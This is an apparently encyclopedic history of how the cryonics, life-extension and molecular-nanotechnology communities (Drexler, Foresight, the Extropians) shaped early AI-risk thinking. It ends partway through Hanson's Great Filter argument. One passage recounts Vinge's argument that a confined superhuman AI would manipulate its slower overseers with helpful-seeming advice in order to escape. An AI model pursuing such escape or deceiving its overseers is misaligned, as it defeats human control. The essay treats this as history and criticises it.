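# How the longevity and nanotechnology communities shaped early AI risk priorities

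## Background: life extension, molecular nanotechnology and early AI risk

The first organised work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) came from a small, mostly American circle of people who also hoped to end ageing, preserve the dead by freezing them and build machines atom by atom. The circle formed around *Engines of Creation*, a popular 1986 book on nanotechnology by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, and around the meetings and mailing lists that followed it. Some of its members later founded, staffed or funded the institutes that turned AI risk into a field of study. It is less clear whether they also gave the field its ideas, because several of those ideas were in print before the circle existed.

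Life extension aims to slow, stop or reverse ageing so that people live much longer, perhaps indefinitely. Cryonics is the fallback for anyone who dies too early to benefit. Its practitioners cool a person to a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Few people have taken it up. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) put the total at about 250 since the 1960s.

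Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposed technology for building things by placing molecules with atomic precision. It relies on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that bonds atoms or molecules together under programmed control. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science at a very small scale, and does not use assemblers.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself one of the movement's organisers, traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957 and its modern definition to Max More. More's followers, who were mostly libertarian, called themselves Extropians.

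### How the three interests fit together

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, made the founding argument for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he printed himself in 1962 and Doubleday published in a trade edition in 1964. A body keeps indefinitely if it is cold enough, because chemical activity almost stops. Ettinger assumed that "if civilization endures" medicine will eventually be able to repair almost any damage to the body, including damage from freezing (first page, quoted in bheater's *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*). He therefore thought that a person whom today's doctors cannot save has something to gain from being frozen and nothing to lose.

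Ettinger traced his interest in cryonics to "The Jameson Satellite", a 1931 pulp magazine story, according to the historian Jill Lepore in *The Iceman*. Lepore adds that laboratory scientists do not generally expect the dead to be revived. In *Physics and life prolongation*, published in *Physics Today*, the physicist Gerald Feinberg (1966) wrote that freezing might let the dying benefit from future medicine, though many problems remained. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. The psychology professor James Bedford is the only person frozen before 1974 who is still in storage.

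Ettinger's argument depended almost entirely on his assumption about future repair, but in the 1960s the repair technology was largely unspecified. Nanotechnology later provided a specific proposal. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle explained that cryonics needed something of this kind because freezing probably does more damage than tissue can heal by itself. Much of the repair therefore has to come from outside. He saw no law of physics that forbids this, and a patient in liquid nitrogen can wait centuries. On this view, judging whether cryonics is feasible requires forecasting what technology will be able to do at its limits. *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), the journal version of the argument, describes the patient as being on the way to the medical facilities of the late 21st or 22nd century.

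Cryonicists worked some of this out in detail. *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991), which the cryonics company Alcor reprinted, describes first replacing the ice in the brain with a network of repair machinery while the tissue is still glassy and solid. The machinery repairs the gross structural damage at roughly −100 to −30 °C. Most repairs inside the cells happen once the brain is warmer, when ordinary biological self-repair can do much of the work. No one has built any part of this, but it shows that a cryonicist in 1991 was hoping for Drexler's kind of machine specifically. Better freezing would not have removed the need for such machines. Ben Best points out in *Cryonics − Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that a patient preserved without any ice damage would still have the disease and old age that killed them. Machines able to fix those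 could also treat living people, which links cryonics to life extension.

AI was expected to help design what nanotechnology would build. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote and prepare for molecular nanotechnology, explains in its own history that the ability to put atoms where you want them is much more valuable if you can also work out which arrangements are useful. Drexler therefore looked to machine intelligence to automate science and engineering, leaving open whether such machines would be conscious. One person could easily hold all three interests, because cryonics depends on a repair technology that molecular nanotechnology might supply and advanced AI might design. The dependence on AI is weaker, since human engineers could in principle do the design work slowly while the patients remained preserved.

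People who hoped to be revived from cryonic storage also had a motive to think about catastrophe. Ettinger's argument for cryonics holds only "if civilization endures," so anyone in storage has a direct stake in whether it does. A technology that can rebuild a brain cell by cell could also make weapons on a scale no one has seen, and *Engines of Creation* discussed both possibilities. This motive alone did not determine which catastrophe to focus on or what to do about it.

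Many early Foresight members came from the L5 Society, founded in 1975 to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for large orbiting colonies. Their interest in space fit Foresight's goals, since Foresight expected assemblers to make access to space cheap as well as end disease. Bostrom describes the space, cryonics, life extension and futurist groups of the 1970s and 1980s as often isolated from one another and without a shared worldview, so the overlap at Foresight was new.

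Hostility from outside may have pushed the two communities closer together. Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and of molecular nanotechnology had made the same mistakes. Both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and both were rude about scientists in neighboring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by excluding them. According to one cryonicist, whose account Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this slowed either field, since the basic claims were doubtful anyway. Still, people excluded from professional societies have good reason to set up their own institutes and conferences, and to be comfortable with ideas that established scientists dismiss.

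### Good, Vinge and runaway machine intelligence

The longevity and nanotechnology communities were not the first to fear that machines might outgrow their makers. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots destroy humanity. By October 1964, the theme was familiar enough to appear in a business magazine. Gilbert Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster before turning to the electronic computer.

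The British statistician Irving John Good explained how AI could become dangerous. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already contained most of his argument. Good wrote that once people build a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will follow, which may end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is roughly the problem of AI alignment, described three years before Ettinger's book and twenty-seven years before Drexler's.

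His better-known statement is a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* records. The argument runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
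3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people can design, including better machines of its own kind.
4. The improved machines could do the same again, so that an "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

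The fourth step needs a premise that Good did not spell out, that the gains do not shrink too quickly. If each generation of machines improved on the last by only half as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at twice the first improvement, and there would be no explosion. Later writers often drop the condition attached to the fifth step. Bostrom's history, for example, ends its quotation of the passage just before the condition. Good's view was also not simply alarmist, since he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated that one would more probably than not exist before the year 2000. Both lines appear in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

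Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its lasting name, the Singularity. He first used the term in print in a short piece for *Omni* magazine, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates to January 1983. Ten years later, he presented a full account at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the Singularity as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge credited the word to John von Neumann, whose remark about an approaching "essential singularity" Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958, but thought von Neumann had meant only very fast ordinary progress.

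Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological methods could improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never happen. Some researchers thought single neurons were so complex that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, in which case hardware progress might stall before closing the gap. But Vinge argued that if superhuman intelligence was possible, it would be created, because any government that banned a step in automation would only give others the advantage.

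Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Human extinction was one possible result. Vinge disagreed with Drexler, who had accepted that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but had proposed to use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither would work. To explain why confinement would fail, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about ten years to plan for every five minutes that passed outside, and would eventually offer the masters helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's escape. He thought built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition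 would favour builders who left them out.

Both replies are open to question. The prisoner in the house wants to get out, and Vinge gives no reason why a machine would. But the exchange brings Good's argument and Drexler's book together in a single text, which also discusses life extension. In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, people would become their own successors and immortality would be within reach, although he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a tape loop. He had hoped that enhancing humans would be safer than building AI, but came to doubt it because humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

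### Four kinds of evidence

Shared people, venues and funding can link the longevity and nanotechnology circle to later work on AI risk, as can an argument that a reader can trace from one text to another. Such an argument is the strongest evidence. The other three kinds can badly mislead a historian, as a case from the history of nanotechnology shows.

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk at Caltech, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", about "manipulating and controlling things on a small scale" (extract in NIMS's *Richard Feynman's Talk at Caltech in 1959*). Nanotechnologists came to treat it as the founding text of their field. The anthropologist Chris Toumey examined its influence in *Apostolic Succession* (2005) and found three citations of the talk in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. He also wrote to the scientists behind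 three breakthroughs: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the atomic force microscope and the first manipulation of single atoms. The four who answered all denied that Feynman had influenced their work. Inventors have an interest in their own originality, but the small number of citations supports their account, as do the patents for the two microscopes, which do not mention Feynman. Toumey compares Feynman with Gregor Mendel, who discovered the principles of genetics first but had no part in their rediscovery.

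Foresight's history presents Drexler's first technical paper, published in 1981, as a way of carrying out Feynman's vision, but Drexler told Toumey that he came across a mention of Feynman's talk while looking up references for the paper. Drexler and Feynman met once, at a party in Drexler's apartment in 1981, where they discussed the paper's implications. A historian who knew only that they had similar ideas and had attended the same party would probably conclude, wrongly, that the meeting had led to the paper.

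Overlapping membership is misleading evidence that one community influenced another, because a person can hold two beliefs for separate reasons or be drawn to both by temperament. A cryonicist who worries about AI may have got the worry from I. J. Good or from a novel. Even reading a text may not affect someone's work. Don Eigler, who first moved single atoms, had read Feynman's talk years before but said that the technical side of his work owed nothing to it. A shared venue shows that people could have come across an idea, but not that they adopted it. For example, the first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on "seed" AI, meaning an AI that can rewrite its own code, but readers may not have taken up the idea. Funding shows which causes a donor was willing to support. Muehlhauser reports that philanthropists kept both cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for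 decades, but a donor who supports two causes need not have carried ideas from one to the other.

Tracing an argument from one text to another is more demanding. The supposed source has to come first, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. Toumey himself credits *Engines of Creation* with stirring the interest in nanotechnology that led to the chemist Richard Smalley's Nobel Prize, but Smalley won it for a discovery made in 1985, a year before the book came out. The later text should also repeat an unusual step, example or proposal, and ideally cite its source. Vinge's reply to Drexler meets all these criteria. He cites *Engines of Creation*, restates its proposal for confining AI and answers it point by point.

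A bare warning about self-improving machines passes none of these tests, because anyone could have taken it from Good. The evidence for inheritance is stronger when a later author uses an idea found in the circle's texts but not in Good's, such as a claim about whether AI or assemblers should come first. This standard will miss some influence, because ideas also spread through conversation, which leaves no citations. In those cases, shared people, venues and money can still help a historian decide whose papers to read.

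## Engines of Creation and the Foresight Institute, 1986 to 1992

Drexler had to justify forecasts about a technology that did not exist. In *Engines of Creation*, he argued that nobody can predict when a new technology will arrive, by which route or at what cost. But commercial and military competition pushes useful technologies towards the limits of physical law, and scientists already know roughly where those limits lie. Drexler called this approach "exploratory engineering", according to the Foresight Institute. Later writers on AI risk reasoned about superhuman minds in much the same way, starting from what physics permits instead of from the machines of their own day.

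The rule causes problems in the last third of the book, which deals with dangers. Drexler's plan for avoiding disaster depends on who builds the first assemblers and what they build next, and knowing the physical limits does not help answer either question.

### Assemblers and replicators

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. Even a transistor in 1986 contained trillions of atoms. Drexler wanted machines that position individual molecules, and he pointed to living cells as proof that such machines were possible. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Drexler expected biochemists to design new proteins that could serve as motors, bearings and arms, and then to use these machines to build tougher and more versatile ones.

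The obvious difficulty was that nobody in 1986 could predict how a long protein chain would fold, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Drexler replied that engineers had an easier problem than biochemists, because they could choose chains that fold predictably, while nothing makes natural proteins fold in ways that people can easily predict.

An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and push it into place, so that mechanical force supplies any energy the reaction needs. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that Drexler did not think assemblers could make anything at all. He wrote that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". They could, however, build more assemblers. A machine that can copy itself in this way is a replicator, and Drexler estimated how fast one would multiply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating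 Machines* reprints the first part of his calculation:

1. An assembler arm contains about a million atoms. A replicator needs several arms, a simple computer of about 100 million atoms and some other parts, which together come to less than 150 million atoms.
2. To leave a wide margin for error, assume a billion atoms instead.
3. An arm that places a million atoms per second finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.
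4. The copy then starts copying itself too, so the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds, one replicator has become 2^(*t*/1000).

If a replicator and all its copies each take 1,000 seconds to make another, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one replicator becomes about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones. The 69 billion would still be hard to see, since they would weigh a little over a milligram in total if their atoms are carbon. If the doubling continued, the replicators would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38. Drexler added that this would happen only "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

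Drexler's calculation shows how quickly replicators could multiply with unlimited supplies, but he needed a separate argument to show that they would find those supplies outdoors. Some bacteria double almost as quickly as his replicator and have not buried the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Replication also differs from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine is better than the one before, because every replicator is exactly as capable as the first.

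### Automated engineering

*Engines of Creation* has a chapter on AI because assemblers need designs to build from. Drexler distinguished two kinds of AI. Technical AI is "adapted to deal with the physical world" and leads to automated engineering and science. Social AI is "adapted to deal with human minds" and leads to machines that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which.

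Drexler thought technical AI would have more effect on the technology race and might well be easier to build. To pass the Turing test, a machine has to imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking as well as be intelligent, while a machine that designs engines only has to design good ones. A computer could therefore become extremely powerful and still be bad at conversation, so its conversation would be a bad guide to how much it could change the world. Later arguments about AI risk also tend to define the danger by what a system can do rather than how human it seems. Drexler kept his interest in AI as an engineering tool and, according to his *About the Author*, now advises the Centre for the Governance of AI.

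Drexler's main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won the 1981 national tournament of a science fiction war game with about 200 pages of rules. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again with EURISKO in 1982. The program had succeeded at design, but it was given the rules of the game, many of which an engineer working with molecules would have to discover.

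Drexler expected AI and assemblers to speed up each other's development. Better design software would help engineers develop assemblers, which would then build much smaller and faster computers and give researchers the instruments to study the brain in detail. Electronic switches can work about a million times faster than neurons, so a machine with the brain's structure could do more than a century of human thinking in an hour. Some of that thinking would go into designing better assemblers and computers, and the process would repeat. Vinge's thought experiment about a prisoner assumes the same speed advantage.

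An engineer who thinks faster still has to wait for test results, and some tests are slow. Drexler's partial answer was that small machines move quickly and assemblers could carry out many experiments at once. AI and nanotechnology also depend on each other less than it may appear, because AI researchers can make progress with ordinary computers and engineers can make progress without AI. Either technology might therefore arrive long before the other. Drexler's account does not settle which order would be safer.

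### Cell repair and biostasis

Drexler was talking to life extension enthusiasts about his ideas before the book came out. Drexler (1985), in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, told the Lake Tahoe Life Extension Festival about a technology that could let people live indefinitely in perfect health. *Cryonics* printed the talk over the following winter. He said he had come to the idea at MIT by thinking as an engineer about what future technology would make possible, not by wishing for long life and then looking for a way to get it. This is only his own account, and he had reason to give it if he wanted to be taken seriously, but it fits the rest of his work, in which medicine is one of many uses for assemblers.

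Drexler based his case for cell repair machines on things that already happen in biology. In *Cell Repair Machines II* (1985), he noted that the parts of a cell move around inside it, so small machines could as well. Biologists can push needles into cells and operate on chromosomes, sometimes without killing the cell, so machines could also get in. Molecular machines can identify molecular structures, take them apart and put them back together. Drexler argued that, with a computer to direct the work, these abilities seemed to be all that cell repair required. In *Engines of Creation*, he applied this to ageing, which he saw as the result of molecules and cells falling into disorder, and argued that machines that restored the order would restore youth.

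A working medical treatment would require much more than a list of possible operations. The machines would need a description of each damaged structure in its healthy state, and in the brain the correct arrangement differs from person to person.

Drexler's chapter on preserving patients builds on the one on repair. He used the word biostasis for any method of stopping a patient's metabolism so that doctors can restart it later. In a passage reproduced in *a door to future* (2018), he wrote that the procedure has two parts, "of which we must master only one". Today's doctors need to preserve the patient, and future doctors would do the reviving. A preservation method should therefore be judged, as Merkle also held, by what medicine will eventually be able to repair. A heart that does not restart today proves little if enough of the brain's structure survives to record the patient's memory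 and personality. Drexler suggested fixing the tissue with chemicals and then cooling it into a glassy solid, which would avoid most ice damage.

Drexler described a machine that might carry out the repairs Ettinger had taken for granted, and gave cryonicists a standard for judging their own methods. They soon used both. *Cell Repair Technology* (Wowk, 1988), published in *Cryonics*, argued that mature nanotechnology implied medicine able to reverse ageing and severe freezing injury, and even to replace every tissue outside the brain. The weakness of the standard is that if one assumes future repair is nearly unlimited, almost any preservation looks good enough, and only a patient whose brain structure is lost counts as a failure.

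These chapters also imply that caution can do harm. Someone who expects assemblers to cure ageing must count the deaths that occur during a ban on them as a harm of the ban. Similar reasoning later appeared in arguments about the harm of delaying AI.

### From accidents to active shields

Drexler's chapter on dangers begins with assemblers and AI together. He wrote that both "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth", and that unless people learn to live safely with such machines, the future will probably be "both exciting and short".

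Drexler first considered accidents. Early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because transistors are better components, and he thought early replicators could beat living organisms for the same reason. Artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The replicators in this scenario, known as grey goo, are not hostile. Drexler stressed that although they might be superior in an evolutionary sense, "this need not make them valuable". The same distinction between ability and worth is central to later arguments about highly capable AI systems that pursue worthless goals.

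*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers from every decade since the 1910s who expressed fear of machines multiplying out of control. It credits Drexler as the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

Drexler soon came to think that he had given accidents too much attention. In a 1990 afterword, he compared a replicator to a car, which needs petrol, oil and brake fluid. No accident could make a car live in the woods and refuel from tree sap. An engineer would have to work hard to build such a car, or to make a replicator designed for a tank of special chemicals survive outside it. The problem, he wrote, was "not one of accidents, but of abuse". This is a strong reply to the original scenario because it shows that the ability to survive in the wild is an extra feature that designers can leave out, though it offers no protection from a designer who wants to include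 it.

Deliberate misuse already took up much of the 1986 chapter. Drexler wrote that a nuclear bomb can only destroy, whereas nanomachines and AI systems could "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world". He worried particularly about governments. Even a cruel state has usually needed its people to work and fight wars. If replicators can do the manual work and AI can replace engineers, officials and leaders, a state whose machines all obey it could prosper while "discarding anyone, or even (in principle) everyone".

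Drexler considered several ways to stop the development of assemblers. A scientist who refused to take part would slow the work only slightly, because others would continue it. A country that banned the research would hand the lead to its rivals or drive the work underground. A worldwide treaty would be better, but the research fits in small laboratories and looks like ordinary chemistry, medicine and computing, so inspectors would struggle to catch cheats. Enforcing a ban by conquest would risk a nuclear war to prevent a later danger. He concluded that somebody would build assemblers anyway, and that the useful question was who would do it. This conclusion depends on the technology being cheap to pursue and hard to detect. If assemblers required enormous and conspicuous factories, a treaty would be much easier to police.

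Drexler called the group that develops the technology first the "leading force". Since replicators can multiply weapons as easily as anything else, a small lead in research could quickly become overwhelming military superiority. Drexler hoped that cooperating democracies would have the lead and use it to prepare defences before anyone else could build dangerous replicators. He knew this sounded like a plan for world conquest, so he proposed that a large international group develop the core technology openly, which would give outsiders less reason to suspect a secret weapons programme.

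The leading force would need a way to experiment without causing the accident it wanted to prevent. Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. A researcher sends in instructions, and only data comes out. The device destroys its contents if anyone tries to break in. Many people could then study assemblers without anyone having one outside a sealed laboratory. Drexler also wanted limited assemblers that could make only approved products.

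In the longer run, Drexler relied on "active shields", automated defences that would spread through the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Because the shields would have to work against anything a clever enemy could design, he compared their development to "running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale", with teams building attacks and defences until they found a defence that reliably won.

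Nothing guarantees that such a defence exists. A shield would have to cover every gap an attacker might find, and one able to destroy machines anywhere would itself be dangerous if someone misused it or designed it badly. Eleven years later, in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, Bostrom (1997) was still asking an email list whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. According to Bostrom, Drexler had said he believed a stable outcome was possible. Foresight's *Defend Against Physical Threats* still discusses "multipolar active shields".

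Most steps in Drexler's analysis have a counterpart in later arguments about AI, but most also have another possible source.

| Step in *Engines of Creation* | Counterpart in arguments about AI | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators multiply faster than people can react | An AI improves itself faster than people can react | Good's intelligence explosion |
| Replicators kill without hostility | An AI harms people while pursuing an unrelated goal | The sorcerer's apprentice |
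| Restraint by one country gives rivals the lead | A developer that pauses lets less careful ones overtake it | The nuclear arms race |
| The leading force makes the world safe | Careful developers should build advanced AI first | The wartime race to build the atomic bomb before Germany |
| Sealed laboratories let out only data | Developers confine an AI and limit its contact with the world | The 1976 US containment rules for genetic engineering |
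| Active shields stop dangerous replicators | Defensive AI stops dangerous AI | Missile defence, a major political issue from 1983 |

A later author who repeats one row of the table could easily have found the idea elsewhere. The whole sequence is more distinctive, especially the plan, which neither Good nor Vinge proposed, for a careful group to win the race and use its temporary lead to set up an automated worldwide defence.

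### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute as the book appeared. It aimed to promote the new technologies and to prepare for their dangers. These aims belonged together in Drexler's strategy, because if no one can stop the technology, the people who worry about it have to stay close to those building it. But an organisation that needs scientists to join a field also has reason not to frighten them away.

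The early meetings were mostly about building the field. According to Foresight's history, there were symposia at MIT in January 1987 and in Seattle in February 1989. The first full conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, brought together specialists in protein design, molecular modelling, molecular electronics and atomic imaging. An invitation-only technical conference followed in November 1991. A year later, Foresight held a broader conference for researchers, investors, policymakers and students. People interested in AI could meet people interested in nanotechnology at these events, but the events were not about controlling AI.

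The dangers of nanotechnology got more space in print. Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote a second popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991). In its chapter on safety, they argued that people have a limited supply of concern for long-term problems and should not waste it on trivial or illusory ones. This is an early case of someone in the circle treating attention to risk as scarce, a problem on which later AI risk organisations spent much of their time. In a scenario in the next chapter, Japan leads a race for molecular manufacturing, with Europe second and the United States trying to catch up. Military strategists play out the possible wars and are shaken by what they find. The Foresight Institute has put both chapters online. It did not publish detailed safety guidelines for developers until about a decade after the book.

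It is unclear who paid for all this at the start, as Foresight's history names no founding donor. The first sponsors it names are two members, Marc Arnold and Ted Kaehler, who funded a nanotechnology research prize that Foresight first awarded in 1993. From 1992, members who promised five years of support could attend small annual gatherings as Senior Associates.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI and a professor at MIT, gave Drexler scientific standing. He wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he called Drexler's thinking "technically sound", and later supervised his doctoral thesis. In the foreword, Minsky linked nanotechnology to the circle's interests in longevity and AI, writing that tiny devices could enter cells and "reverse the ravages of age", and that trillions of tiny processors might make up an intelligent machine. He compared the likely effect of AI on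 human thought to that of language and writing. He also warned that everyone's wishes and fears distort their judgement, though he thought Drexler had guarded against this by exposing his ideas to sceptics. The foreword mentions war and poverty but has no warning about machines escaping human control.

Influence between nanotechnologists and AI researchers probably went both ways. Drexler had Minsky's support, was a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and knew AI researchers well. *Engines of Creation* quickly drew attention from the field, including from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), who reviewed it in *Technology Review* that October. It reached a wider audience over the next few years, and Drexler lists a British edition in 1990 and a Japanese translation in 1992.

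### Nanosystems

*Engines of Creation* has few equations, so chemists who doubted that assemblers could work had little to check. Drexler answered them with a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT thesis. It starts with the physics of very small machines, including friction, heat, errors and radiation damage, then moves on to gears and bearings, and finally to computers and complete manufacturing systems.

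One of the main problems is that everything at room temperature jiggles. An assembler arm that shakes by the width of an atom will often put its load in the wrong place. To a good approximation, the typical displacement σ of the arm's tip is given by

σ² = *kT*/*k*ₛ

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *k*ₛ is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a stiff enough arm can usually hit its target. This is why Drexler replaced floppy proteins with rigid, diamond-like materials in his advanced designs. The calculation deals with only one source of error. The molecule also has to react in the intended way when it gets there.

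Drexler estimated that such devices could each perform more than a million assembly operations per second, the same speed he had assumed in 1986. A complete production system could double itself in less than 10,000 seconds. If each doubling took the full 10,000 seconds, the system would double 3.6 times in ten hours and grow about twelvefold, compared with 69 billion times in the earlier example. Completing 36 doublings would take about four days. This is still very fast for a factory, so the economic and military argument still largely holds at the slower rate.

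The economist Robin Hanson thinks *Nanosystems* is Drexler's best book. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he writes that "little in there is likely to be very wrong", although he criticises Drexler for going well beyond physical science in his popular books. Hanson is not a chemist, and a design that breaks no physical law may still be impossible to build with any available tools. Notes from a conversation with Drexler, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), also distinguish the manufacturing abilities in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems*, so support for the calculations in *Nanosystems* does not automatically extend to everything in the earlier book.

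Drexler had also come to favour a factory about the size of a microwave oven over swarms of free-floating assemblers. Its molecular machinery would be fixed in place and supplied with simple chemicals from outside. Such a factory could not escape and consume a forest, but it could still make weapons for its owner.

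## The Extropians and their mailing list, 1988 to 1998

While Drexler was answering the chemists, a younger group accepted most of his conclusions and argued about what would follow from them. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Oxford to California, launched the journal *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. In the early 1990s they founded the Extropy Institute, which held conferences, and started an email list. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom credits the list with introducing many people to transhumanist ideas. More ran the cryonics company Alcor from 2010 to 2020.

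More (1998) defined extropy in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The definition applies equally well to minds, machines and economies, and Extropians wanted more extropy in all of them. Outsiders mostly noticed the exotic material. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) mentions the physics of immortality, time travel and wormholes among the subjects of the Extropians' magazine, and puts Robin Hanson first among its thinkers.

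### The list and its members

The main archive of the list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. *Extropians By Subject*, an index for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages. That month, members started far more threads about supplements, telomeres and other ways to live longer than about AI. They also argued over gun laws, copyright, genetically modified crops and whether Somalia was prospering without a government. A few threads were about machine intelligence, including one called "How to build a Mind". One month is a small sample, but AI was clearly one interest among many.

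Some later writers give the list a very large role. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) treats it as a source of cryptocurrencies, modern thinking about AI, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The archive supports part of this claim, because people who became important in those fields wrote to the list when they were young or unknown. Each of their ideas would have to be checked separately to see whether it came from the list.

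Hanson was posting by August 1996, when he answered points from "Niklas Bostrom", then a graduate student. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, described himself as a subscriber that November, when he was 17. Hal Finney, a programmer who later helped test Bitcoin, was writing about nanotechnology investments by May 1997. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates posts by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, from 1997 to 2003. Dai had come from a list for cryptography activists and later joined LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started, so the same people sometimes continued their conversations in new places for decades.

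Nick Szabo and Drexler also had ties to the Extropians, but the evidence for those ties does not show that either man argued on the list. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* lists Szabo, a computer scientist who developed the idea of contracts that software enforces, as a speaker at the institute's fifth conference. Both men contributed to a set of Extropian forecasts in 1995.

### Death and the state

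Extropians talked about death as an engineering problem. In *NANO*, posted in September 1997, Yudkowsky (1997) made recommendations for whichever group first developed nanotechnology. Before telling anyone, the group should disable most nuclear weapons, keeping a few "for goo outbreaks". A later item on the list was to secretly put machines into every human body to heal wounds, cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

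The post also nearly passes the test for inheritance from *Engines of Creation*, because it repeats both Drexler's worry about goo and his plan for the first group to use its lead to make the world safe. But Drexler's project was meant to be international and open, whereas Yudkowsky's group would operate on everybody without their consent.

Extropians who wanted to end ageing did not necessarily pay for the research. When a magazine article claimed in 2000 that wealthy Extropians were investing massively in a future without ageing and death, Hanson replied to the list, "If only it were true."

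Most Extropians preferred voluntary arrangements to government-run ones. Dai (1998), in *human capital market*, asked why he could not call his broker and sell 100 shares in his own future income. People might want to do so to spread their risks or to get the money sooner. Dai answered that investors know too little about what a person will earn, and that it costs too much to check that sellers keep working. He thought better tracking and monitoring technology might solve both problems. The proposal is very Extropian in using new technology to make a new market possible, but it would also require people to let investors watch them closely.

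The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the group's politics more bluntly in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), writing that they wanted to push every technology forward as fast as possible and "get rid of governments" along the way. That would leave no government to control a technology that turned out to be dangerous. Drexler's answer was for cooperating democracies to take the lead, but a group that distrusted states was not well placed to develop that idea. Yudkowsky's secret benefactors are a kind of unelected world government.

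### Reasoning from physical limits

Hanson's argument about extinction is the best example of the list's confidence in physics. He began with the fact that the sky looks empty:

1. A civilisation that kept growing would want more matter and energy, and would eventually take them from other stars.
2. Not everyone has to want this. As Hanson (1996), in *The Great Filter*, told the list, it probably takes only one "transcendant person" to start an expansion.
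3. An expansion of this kind should be visible from far away, and nearby stars look untouched.
4. Somewhere on the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation, there must therefore be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.
5. If the hard step was an early one, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If the early steps were easy, the hard one is probably still to come.

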